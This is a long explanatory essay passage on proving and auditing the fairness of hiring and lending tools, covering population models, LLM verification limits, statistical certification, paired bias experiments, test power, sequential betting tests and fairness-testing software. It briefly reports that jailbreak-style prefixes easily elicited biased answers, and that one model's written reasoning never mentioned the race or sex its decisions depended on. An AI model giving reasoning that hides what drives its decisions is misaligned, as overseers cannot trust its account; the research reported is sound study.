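All the proofs about a given population show that the impact ratio is at least 0.8 if the applicants match an assumed distribution. They don't show that real applicants match it. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government agency publishing a population model based on census data, which every employer would have to use to check its tool. This would stop employers from picking whichever model their tool passes. But a census describes residents, who may be quite different from the people who apply to a particular call centre. The software of Sun and colleagues draws every feature uniformly from its range unless the user supplies a distribution, and few real groups of applicants are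 distributed uniformly.

Bastani and colleagues say that a company can easily fit a population model to data. A model fitted this way is no more reliable than the data. The hypothetical hiring tool selected 38% of 400 applicants from group B, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends about five percentage points either way. A proof does not narrow that interval, even if its chance of error is one in ten billion.

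If the employer has good data on its applicants, it could instead run the tool on them and count the selections in each group. Albarghouthi and colleagues avoid relying on a particular dataset because it may not represent the population, but a model fitted to the same dataset has the same weakness. For applicants like last year's, counting does nearly as well and requires fewer assumptions. The proof is more useful when there are no suitable applicants to count, such as before the employer starts using the tool or recruits in a new city. It can also show how much an assumption can change before the verdict does, as with the limit of 8 years and 4 months.

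The boxes from branch and bound make it easier to argue about the population model, because whether the tool selects everyone in a box depends only on the tool. An auditor who rejects the employer's model can keep the boxes and recalculate their probabilities under her own. The bounds will be wider if her model puts more people in the undecided boxes, but they will still be valid.

None of this is possible unless the employer publishes the population model along with the claim. Anyone with the application records can then check, without access to the tool, whether experience in group B runs up to nine years.

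## What cannot be proved about large language models and whole decision processes?

Suppose the employer replaces its screening tool with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model receives a prompt containing the employer's instructions and an applicant's CV, and writes "interview" or "reject". The proofs described so far do not extend to this system, because the network is far too large to search, free text makes it unclear what to prove, and many of the steps that decide what happens to an applicant take place outside the network.

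### Computational limits

A verifier determines whether any allowed input can produce a given kind of output, which computer scientists call the reachability problem. For networks with ReLU neurons, this problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is just as hard when the weights and biases take only three different values.

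NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't rule out fast results for a particular network, such as FairQuant's for the 10,000-neuron network. It does make a claim easier to refute than to prove, because there may be no short proof that no counterexample exists.

A second result, undecidability, matters less here. No procedure can determine whether a program has a given behaviour for every possible computer program. This result relies on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A fixed model that reads at most 2,000 tokens and writes at most 150 has a finite number of inputs and outputs, so in principle one could try them all. Undecidability matters again if the model writes programs and someone wants to know what those programs will do.

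In practice, large language models are hard to verify because of their size. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens at about 10^10,000. It adds that existing verifiers need access to the model's weights and are so imprecise on large networks that their results are inconclusive. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) compares the networks in a verification competition, which have at most a few million parameters, with language models, which can have hundreds of billions.

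For a single prompt, it is possible to prove bounds on the probability of a given outcome. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the possible responses, starting with the most probable, and runs a separate program to check each finished one. Suppose it finds that, for a CV with a name typical of group A, the model writes "interview" with probability 55% and "reject" with probability 35%, with the remaining 10% unexplored. The probability of "interview" must then be between 55% and 65%. If the bounds for the same CV with a group B name are 40% and 50%, changing the name makes a difference of between 5 and 25 percentage points.

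Wadhwa and colleagues ran their software on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent this kind of proof. They tested for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language, but not for unfairness. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not get. A proof for one CV also does not guarantee the result for another.

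### What would one prove about free text?

Changing an applicant's group is usually harder on a CV than on an application form, where it means changing one box. A CV may reveal a woman's sex through her first name, her pronouns, a women's football team or a year of maternity leave. Someone has to decide which of these to change and which are part of her qualifications. Individual fairness also requires a measure of how similar two CVs are, and there is no agreed measure.

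Sometimes a model's answer should change when the demographic information in a prompt changes. A man and a woman who ask how to prepare for becoming a parent may need different advice, so Chaudhary and colleagues exclude such questions from their definition of bias. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts according to whether demographic information affects what a correct response requires, using a policy they developed with experts in the relevant fields. A proof that the model treats both prompts in each pair alike would depend on those labels.

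The favourable outcome can be just as unclear. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as recruiters. The models estimated a salary for each applicant, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In one example, the same human resources administrator applies as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. Across all the CVs, GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates were on average $899 higher for the male versions. The five models' job lists favoured men for management only slightly. The recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, though mostly because they repeated words that the researchers had put into the CVs. An employer could call the model nearly fair based on the job lists, though an applicant could still call it unfair because of the salary estimates.

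### The impossibility argument

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose model cannot be fair by the established criteria, even if researchers overcome every practical difficulty of measurement. The argument rests on four premises.

They first consider keeping protected attributes out of the model. Ordinary writing is full of clues to people's sex, age and origin, and removing them damages the text. If a story says that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" also deletes the hint that she went to Brazil. The argument is convincing for training text. An employer can still remove names from the CVs it submits to a model, but other details can still suggest an applicant's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025)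 added college affiliations to anonymised CVs and found that models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

Another premise concerns fairness to the people who produce information. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving them equitable exposure, but a language model that explains how to roast coffee beans may send readers to none of them, which makes exposure obsolete as a criterion. But this is a reason to look for a different criterion, such as whether the websites are paid or credited. The premise also has little to do with hiring.

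The most important premise is that a general-purpose model serves too many populations and purposes. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no useful model can be fair for every population it might be used on, and note that different uses need different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing this information for lending can make the model worse for medicine. The population problem also affects small models, since a recruitment drive could bring the hypothetical hiring tool within the four-fifths rule just by changing who applies. The usual remedy is to specify the population and purpose, which an employer can also do for a language model.

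Finally, they argue that a system built from fair models can still be unfair. This is the best-supported premise because it rests on a theorem (described below). Testing the parts is therefore not enough, but an auditor can still test the whole system.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that new criteria might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has settled how far a model can satisfy the existing ones. The argument defeats the general claim "our language model is fair", but not a claim about one model, with one prompt, screening call-centre applicants in one year. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts like this.

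### What lies outside the model

Even a complete proof about the network would not cover the employer's hiring process. Before the network runs, someone writes the instructions, and other software may retrieve a job description or notes on current staff and add them to the prompt. Afterwards, the employer applies a cut-off and recruiters make changes. If the employer later retrains the model on the people it hired, the data will not show which rejected applicants would have done well. Dolcetti and colleagues observe that few verification methods deal with the whole process, and that a system is safe only if its components and the interactions between them are safe.

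Updates are a problem even if nobody means to change the model's behaviour. A company may compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A proof about the original weights would not cover the compressed ones. *QuantiBias* (2026) provides a test that compares the compressed model with the original. The compressed model fails if, for example, the share of its answers that endorse a stereotype is at least three percentage points higher and the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies above zero.

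### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied what happens when several fair decision rules work together. In one of their examples, two employers use the same partly random screening rule. Half of the applicants in group A are highly qualified and always pass, and the other half each have a 50% chance of passing. Everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of passing. The rule therefore selects 75% of each group.

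Now suppose everyone applies to both employers, which decide independently. Someone in group B fails both screens with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. In group A, half the applicants never fail and the other half fail both with probability 25%, so the overall probability is 12.5%.

| | Pass one screen | Pass at least one of two | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Group B | 75% | 93.75% | 56.25% |

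Group B does better if applicants need only one interview offer. If the two screens are consecutive stages at one employer and applicants must pass both, group A does better. Each screen on its own meets demographic parity exactly, and no test of a single screen would reveal either gap.

Dwork and Ilvento note that the OR case, in which one success is enough, brings individual applicants' chances closer together, so it is debatable whether the new gap between groups is unfair. Their other main example is harder to excuse. A jobs advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page, and each treats people fairly by its own product's standards. Suppose the jobs advertiser bids for half of all qualified people, whatever their sex, while the household goods advertiser bids for 60% of women and 20% of men and always wins when it bids. The job advert then reaches 20%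 of qualified women and 40% of qualified men. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this kind of failure is possible for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity and for any rule about who wins.

If the jobs advertiser responds by bidding for more women, it may mainly reach women the household advertiser doesn't want. The totals for men and women could then match even though mothers of young children still rarely see the jobs advert. It is better to pick one advertiser at random first and then apply only that advertiser's rule. This preserves fairness for both products, but fewer people see an advert.

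Dwork and Ilvento also show that rules that look unfair on their own can combine into a fair system. A test of one component is therefore inconclusive about the whole system, whether the component passes or fails.

### Certificates for a set of prompts

Nobody can check every prompt, so researchers have turned to statistical certification. Chaudhary and colleagues start with a distribution of prompts, which plays the same role as a population model. Their software draws a prompt at random, makes versions that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, and submits them all to the model. A separate program, the bias detector, checks whether the responses differ in a biased way. After many draws, the software calculates a confidence interval for the probability that the model responds without bias.

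If 50 sets of prompts produced no biased responses, the 95% interval would run from about 93% to 100%. With 1,000 such sets, it would start at about 99.6%. The method needs only black-box access, so the size of the model hardly matters.

A certificate covers only the distribution its prompts came from. Chaudhary and colleagues added prefixes to ordinary prompts, using either random tokens or variations on known "jailbreaks" (text written to defeat a model's safety training). They found that many of these prefixes easily produced biased responses, and that larger models were not consistently fairer. These results are useful to a company that runs a public chatbot, but an employer would learn more from a distribution based on its own applicants' CVs. Mistakes made by the bias detector, which the user chooses, also carry over into the certificate.

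### Experiments in hiring and lending

Most of the evidence about language models in hiring and lending comes from paired experiments, in which researchers submit the same application twice and change only the clues to the person's group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job adverts. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

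GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American firms. None of the 13 models from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white candidates; nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The panel ends in April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since then, so the pattern may have changed again.

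The gap can be small even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Each of the newer models, including the four with no clear gap, gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs. The strict claim that changing the name never changes the decision is therefore false for all 14 models, so even better verification software could not prove it.

A model's answers can change for reasons other than race or sex, such as harmless changes in wording, and some models give different answers to identical requests. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) separates random variation from bias in models that rate call-centre workers. In one model, 10.57% of the judgements changed between counterfactual versions, against a baseline of 0%. In another, 10.88% changed, against a baseline of 9%. Random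 variation could therefore explain most of the changes in the second model but none in the first.

Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Each of the five models estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from describing men as, say, "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still significantly raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role.

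The largest gaps come from lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) submitted each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models, once with its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of New York applications with a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% with a mostly white one. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out, so these figures measure how the models use that information rather than how often lenders supply it.

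Another model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of approval rates alone would have passed it. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, and rejected applicants rely on those reasons to know what to fix. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help, and across the models they widened the gap in the use of the vague reason "Other".

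### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

The hiring experiment of Gao and colleagues also included Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap of any model in favour of Black candidates. In the mortgage experiment, the same model had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods. The experiments differ in the task, the clue to race and the prompt, so they don't contradict each other. But a lender that relied on the hiring result would have expected the opposite of the mortgage result.

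Scores can change even within one task. Karvonen and Marks began with simple hiring tests in which the prompt told the models not to discriminate, and the racial gaps were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models of the time showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering, and returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

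An employer could quickly make any of these changes without thinking of them as changes to the tool. For instance, Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that had it, but an employer might well leave it on. A fairness claim about a language model should therefore specify the model version, the whole prompt, the answer format and the selection rate.

Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace testing its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. They had more success reducing bias in open models, where they found the internal signals that correspond to race and sex and set them to a neutral value. This kept the gaps between groups below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, including the one with college affiliations. The method is promising,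 but it is supported by tests rather than proof, and another employer's prompt may differ from those tested.

### Would AI-written proofs help?

AI systems now write large machine-checked proofs, which could greatly reduce the work of verification. A small, trusted program checks every step, so an auditor need not trust the AI that found the proof. Dolcetti and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which AI models suggest properties and intermediate steps and conventional verification tools check them.

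Someone still has to choose what to prove. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) used an automated theorem prover to check COMPAS and a loan-approval model against ethical rules on matters such as the use of sensitive features. Both systems met some of the rules and broke others. But Priya T.V. and Rao wrote the rules themselves, and a theorem prover could not have determined whether to prefer ProPublica's standard or Northpointe's.

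AI can also help write down the conditions. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing the prompts and tests in a statistical certificate. They report that leading language models write correct programs in it without examples. The user then doesn't need to program, but must still decide which prompts matter and what counts as bias. An AI could also suggest a population model, but the employer would still have to check it against real applicants.

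Proofs that take less work to produce may be most useful for the ordinary software around a language model. Suppose the employer's software deletes the name and sex fields from every application before it assembles the prompt. If a proof shows that it always does this, two applications that differ only in those fields produce the same prompt and therefore have the same chance of an interview. The proof doesn't require any analysis of the network, so it stays valid when the employer switches to a new model. It doesn't cover other details that can reveal an applicant's sex, such as a women's football team listed on the CV.

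## What can statistical testing establish, and with how much data?

The reliability of a proof about selection rates depends on how accurate its population model is. A statistical test instead uses a sample of real decisions, and the main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. The hypothetical hiring tool selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 152 of 400 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76.

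If the employer's claim covers only those 1,000 people, nobody needs a test. Their ratio was 0.76, which is below the four-fifths line of 0.8. But if the claim is about how the tool treats applicants in general, the 1,000 are only a sample, and another 1,000 similar people would have produced a somewhat different ratio.

### How precise is a ratio of 0.76?

The usual calculation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because errors in the logarithm are more symmetrical than errors in the ratio itself. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth, is

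√(1/152 − 1/400 + 1/300 − 1/600) = 0.076

The logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.423 to −0.126, which corresponds to ratios of 0.66 to 0.88.

The whole interval lies below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the tool selected both groups at the same rate in the long run, a gap this wide would turn up about once in 5,000 samples. The data therefore show that the tool favours group A. But 0.8 is well inside the interval, so they don't show whether the tool does so by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The employer could truthfully report "no statistically significant breach of the four-fifths rule", and a critic "a highly significant disparity".

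Suppose the true ratio really is 0.76, and a regulator uses a one-sided 5% test. Such a test looks only for ratios below 0.8, and has at most a 5% chance of finding a breach when there is none. With 1,000 applicants, it would catch this tool only about 17% of the time. For an 80% chance, the regulator would need

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 5.75 / (ln 0.76 − ln 0.8)² ≈ 13,500 applicants

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The 5.75 is the square of the standard error, multiplied by the 1,000 applicants it was based on. The bottom line is the squared distance between the true ratio and the legal one, so the number grows very quickly as the ratio approaches 0.8:

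| True impact ratio | Applicants needed for an 80% chance of detecting a breach |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 560 |
| 0.70 | 2,200 |
| 0.76 | 13,500 |
| 0.79 | 215,000 |

These figures assume that the tool selects half of group A and that 60% of applicants belong to A. Testing a tool that selects a smaller share of applicants takes far more data, because precision depends mainly on the number selected. At selection rates of 5% and 3.8%, the ratio is still 0.76, but the regulator would need about 223,000 applicants, which few employers ever have. The tool's developer could pool its customers' records, but the result would describe an average customer and might not be accurate for any of them.

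### Who loses when the data are inconclusive?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this kind of test to a trial. In this comparison, the null hypothesis, the statement assumed true until the data contradict it, corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn the presumption has the burden of proof. The error rate that the test allows corresponds to how often the law allows the presumption to be overturned wrongly.

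An auditor can presume that the tool complies with the four-fifths rule or that it does not. With group A's figures held fixed and a one-sided 5% test, the two presumptions work out like this:

| | Presumption of compliance | Presumption of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The true ratio is at least 0.8 | The true ratio is below 0.8 |
| Who needs the evidence | The regulator or critic | The employer |
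| Result that overturns it | 140 or fewer of B's 400 applicants selected | 180 or more selected |
| The 5% limits the chance of | Condemning a tool that complies | Clearing a tool that does not |
| Verdict on the actual 152 | Complies | Does not comply |

For any result from 141 to 179, the verdict depends only on who bears the burden of proof. With this little data, whoever writes that rule has more influence than the auditor. The draft European standard prEN 18283 puts the burden on the developer.

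The presumption also affects how much evidence the auditor sees. Cen and Alur point out that a company presumed compliant has no reason to volunteer data, since any gap in the evidence helps it. If the employer had records of 13,500 applicants and a true ratio of 0.76, it could cut its risk of being caught from 80% to 17% by handing over only 1,000 of them. Withholding records would hurt the employer if it were presumed non-compliant instead.

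That is a strong argument for making companies prove compliance, but small employers would struggle to do so even with a compliant tool. If a tool selects both groups at exactly the same rate, an employer with 100 applicants would still fail to prove compliance about seven times in ten. It would need around 520 applicants for an 80% chance of proving it. A regulator could exempt small employers or accept a higher error rate from them, but either choice would let more unfair tools through.

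The comparison with a trial can also mislead. A 5% error rate doesn't mean that a tool that fails the test has a 95% chance of breaking the rule, because that chance also depends on how many tools break it. Cen and Alur describe an auditor who reports that a system complies unless the evidence shows otherwise, which would be an odd summary of the data when the best estimate is a breach. An auditor doesn't have to reach a verdict as a court does, and can publish the interval instead.

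Cen and Alur criticise New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of hiring tools, for requiring statistical significance without stating a null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can only be evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it does comply, an auditor told to collect data until the result is significant can succeed only by getting a false alarm, which she will eventually get if she keeps testing.

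### Testing many groups at once

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of groups an auditor tests. If none of 20 groups is at a disadvantage, testing each one at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Reporting only the group that failed would make a fair tool look unfair, and a company could hide real unfairness by reporting only the groups that passed.

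*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers separate methods for certifying that a model performs adequately for a list of groups and for flagging groups where it performs poorly. The certification method calculates margins of error that hold for every group simultaneously. It repeatedly draws new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates each group's result. For each sample, it records the largest deviation from the original results, after rescaling so that tiny groups don't dominate. It then sets the margins wide enough to cover that largest deviation in, say, 95% of the samples.

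To flag groups that the model treats badly, Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. With 50 groups and a limit of 10%, the software ranks the groups from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It then finds the lowest-ranked group whose p-value (the probability of evidence at least this strong if there were no violation) is no more than its rank times 0.2%. It flags that group and every group above it. This standard is looser than the one for certificates because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness, though an employer facing a lawsuit might not.

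They applied both methods to 6,781 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, covering every combination of race, sex and age group. With false flags limited to 10%, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average. The software flagged younger Black defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25, so part of what ProPublica reported as a racial disparity is concentrated among the young.

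Northpointe had defended COMPAS on the grounds that its labels were equally reliable for both races. The data favoured the company on race, since, with 90% confidence, Black defendants labelled higher-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. But by the same standard COMPAS did poorly for women, who hardly featured in the original dispute. The label was at least five percentage points less reliable than average for women overall, women under 25 and white women under 25.

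The guarantees hold exactly only for large samples. In one simulation with a permitted error rate of 10%, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 records and in 9.5% with 1,600. With small samples, the method also fails to certify many groups that deserve a certificate. In another simulation, it certified 14.5% of the deserving groups with 100 records and 71% with 1,600. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also warns that very small groups add statistical uncertainty.

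A violation can nevertheless be easier to prove in smaller groups if the disparity within them is larger. In the hiring example, the selection rate of women in B is 0.45 times that of women in A, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.58. If the true ratio were 0.8, a result this low would occur about four times in a million, so it remains significant after correcting for the few comparisons possible among four groups. The 1,000 decisions are therefore enough to establish a violation among women, although they are inconclusive for A and B as a whole.

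### Checking again and again

Suppose an employer uses its hiring tool all year, and an auditor wants to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence of unfairness is strong enough. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because repeating them raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tool is fair and she runs a 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches of applicants, she has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

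Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem with an imaginary gambler. She starts with £1, looks at one applicant from each group at a time, and bets that the tool is unfair. If she stakes a fifth of her money on the tool favouring group A, her money grows by 20% when the tool selects only the applicant from A, shrinks by 20% when it selects only the applicant from B, and stays the same when it treats both alike.

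If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely and her money doesn't grow on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, for as long as she likes, and declare the tool unfair if the total reaches £20. Her overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) defines such tests by the requirement that the false alarm rate stay within its limit whenever the tester chooses to stop.

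With the hiring tool's rates of 50% and 38%, the gambler wins on 31% of pairs and loses on 19%. She would reach £20 after roughly 220 pairs on average. In practice nobody knows in advance which group the tool favours, so the method of Chugg and colleagues starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it in the light of earlier results. For a gap of Δ and an error rate of α, they prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

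(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²))

Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the wait. If the claim allows a tolerance, only the part of the gap above the tolerance counts. The hiring tool's gap is 12 percentage points, so a tolerance of 10 points leaves only 2 points, and the bound becomes about 54 times as large.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with an ordinary test on credit, census and health insurance data. When they repeated the ordinary test after every batch without correction, it raised false alarms far more often than intended. Halving the permitted error rate at each new batch fixed this, but the test then usually took longer than betting to detect unfairness. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as might happen when a developer updates its software. Betting kept its guarantee, while the corrected test sometimes exceeded its permitted error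 rate.

The betting test assumes the tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise. If the gambler still has about £1 after five years, the tool may be fair, or its gap may be too small to have shown up yet. The test can also miss a temporary gap, because eventual detection is guaranteed only if the gap lasts. A tool that disadvantages group B only during one busy month might never trigger the alarm.

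### Choosing which cases to submit

So far the auditor has had to take applicants as they come. With black-box access she can submit cases of her own, and she can learn much more from well-chosen cases than from random ones. Suppose she knows that a tool selects everyone above some cut-off between 0 and 10 years' experience. She submits a form with 5 years, then one with 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Ten forms locate the cut-off to within four days, far more precisely than ten random applicants would. She can then use each group's records to count how many people are above it.

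*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies the same idea to more complicated models. Its software, ALeBi, starts with a list of every way in which a model of a given type could compare people from different groups. It then draws one person from each group at random. If every possibility left on the list gives the same comparison of these people, ALeBi moves on without a query. Otherwise it sends a query to find out which of them the model favours, if any, and deletes every possibility that gave the wrong answer. The auditor never sees the individual decisions, which makes it harder for her to copy the model.

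How many questions this saves depends on the type of model. For some types, making the comparisons ten times as accurate adds relatively few questions. For others, choosing questions carefully has no real advantage over choosing them at random, and ten times the accuracy can take about ten times as many questions. Ajarra and Basu prove upper and lower limits on the number of questions needed, and the two limits nearly match in many cases.

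In an experiment with the COMPAS data and a linear model, ALeBi's estimate of the gap in selection rates was off by 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for an earlier active method. Another version still works if the company falsifies fewer than half of its answers, but it needs many more questions.

These errors are tiny compared with the hiring tool's interval, but they measure something different. ALeBi estimates how a model treats a known pool of people, so it removes uncertainty about the model but not about who will apply next year. Its guarantee also requires the auditor to know what type of model she is testing. In the cut-off example, if the tool had a hidden rule rejecting everyone with more than nine years' experience, she could easily miss it with her ten forms.

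### Searching for a counterexample

Software engineers have built many tools that search for a pair of forms that would refute the claim that a protected attribute never changes a decision. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) calls such a pair a "witness" to the model's unfairness.

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) presented Themis, an early tool that fills in forms at random, changes the protected attribute on each and counts how often the output changes. It stops once the margin of error is small enough. They tried it on 20 systems that predict income or creditworthiness, including 12 designed to avoid discrimination. One decision tree, designed to be fair to both sexes, gave men and women the same output at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing the sex on the form changed the output for 11.27% of forms, and the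 rates stayed close because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The same tree had a gap of more than 36 points between races, which it was not designed to avoid.

Testing random forms is inefficient when violations are rare. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) therefore adds a second stage. Its tool, Aequitas, searches at random until it finds a discriminatory pair, then makes small changes to the other features, such as adding or subtracting one year of experience, because similar people probably get similar treatment. More advanced versions learn which changes keep producing violations and try those more often. Up to 70% of the forms that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, but this doesn't measure the share of applicants affected, because the search targets areas where violations are common. According to a later survey, also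 called *Fairness Testing* (2022), another tool first approximates the model with a decision tree and then uses the tree's branches to find starting points.

Newer tools use knowledge about how features are related. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) looks for the feature that the protected attribute influences most strongly, such as marital status for age, and uses it to guide the search. This improved existing tools in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons and found up to 420 more violations. However, its definition of a violation allows the two people to differ in both age and marital status. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), which uses discriminatory pairs to explain and repair unfair programs, also updates related features when it changes the protected attribute. Pairs like these can reveal a proxy, but an auditor should rerun a pair with only the age changed before using it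 against the claim that age alone never matters.

A search that finds no violations doesn't prove that a model is fair. Udeshi and colleagues argue that if Aequitas finds none, the model is fair with high probability, but their argument works only for violations that are reasonably common. A sample of 1,000 random forms will almost certainly include a discriminatory one if 1% of all possible forms are discriminatory, but will miss 99.9% of the time if only one in a million is. If 3,000 random forms reveal no violations, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 possible forms is discriminatory. This is little evidence about real applicants, because their forms aren't a random sample of all possible forms.

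The number of violations found depends on the search tool as well as the model. On one income network, Akash and colleagues' solver found an average of 18.6 violations, while Fairify found 0.6. A company that reports "our tests found no discriminatory pairs" should therefore say which tool it used and for how long, though even with those details the report would not prove that no such pairs exist. A long list of pairs also doesn't show that one group does worse overall. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) distinguishes finding individual violations from testing for differences between groups.

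### When nobody recorded the group

All the calculations about rates assume that the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to. Often she doesn't, because the employer never asked or many applicants declined to answer, a problem that also affects published audits. A common substitute is to guess sex from first names, or race from surnames and home addresses. The guesses may be quite accurate and still give the wrong verdict, as the hiring example shows:

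| Source of the group labels | Apparent impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Applicants' own answers | 0.76 |
| Guesses right for 90% of each group, with errors unrelated to the tool's decisions | 0.81 |
| Guesses right for 80% of each group, with errors unrelated to the tool's decisions | 0.85 |
| Guesses right for 90% of each group, but the tool selected 30 of the 40 people from B mistaken for A | 0.70 |

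When the errors are unrelated to the decisions, they mix the two groups and make the groups' selection rates look more alike. With guesses that are 90% accurate, the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this with a little algebra. But the errors may well be related to the decisions. People from B whose names or addresses resemble those of A may have had similar schooling to A, or the tool may respond to the address. In the last row, errors of this kind make the disparity look worse than it is. Giving each person a probability of belonging to B instead of a definite guess doesn't remove the problem, because people with the same probability can still be treated differently according to their actual group.

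The auditor can report bounds on the ratio of B's selection rate to A's without assuming anything about how the errors relate to the decisions. In the second row, the tool selected 285 of the 580 people who seemed to belong to A and 167 of the 420 who seemed to belong to B. Suppose she knows from similar data that 40 of the 580 really belong to B and 60 of the 420 really belong to A, but not which ones. If the tool selected none of those 40 and all of those 60, it selected 345 of the 600 people in A and 107 of the 400 in B, and the ratio is 0.47. If it selected all of the 40 and none of the 60, it selected 245 people from A and 207 from B, and the ratio is 1.27.

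With bounds that wide, an auditor can't tell which group is at a disadvantage. If the guesses are right for 98% of each group, the bounds narrow to 0.69 and 0.85, a range that still includes 0.8 and doesn't account for sampling error. The bounds show how much the single figure of 0.81, which many auditors will be tempted to publish instead, depends on an assumption about the errors. When both bounds are on the same side of 0.8, the verdict doesn't depend on that assumption.

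## What access does an auditor need, and what can an audit guarantee?

When an auditor has to guess applicants' demographic groups from their names, it is usually because the employer never recorded the groups or won't share them. How much she can find out depends largely on what the employer lets her see, and the public learns of her findings only if she is allowed to report them. Even with complete access, her findings apply only to the model she examined, which the employer could replace the following week.

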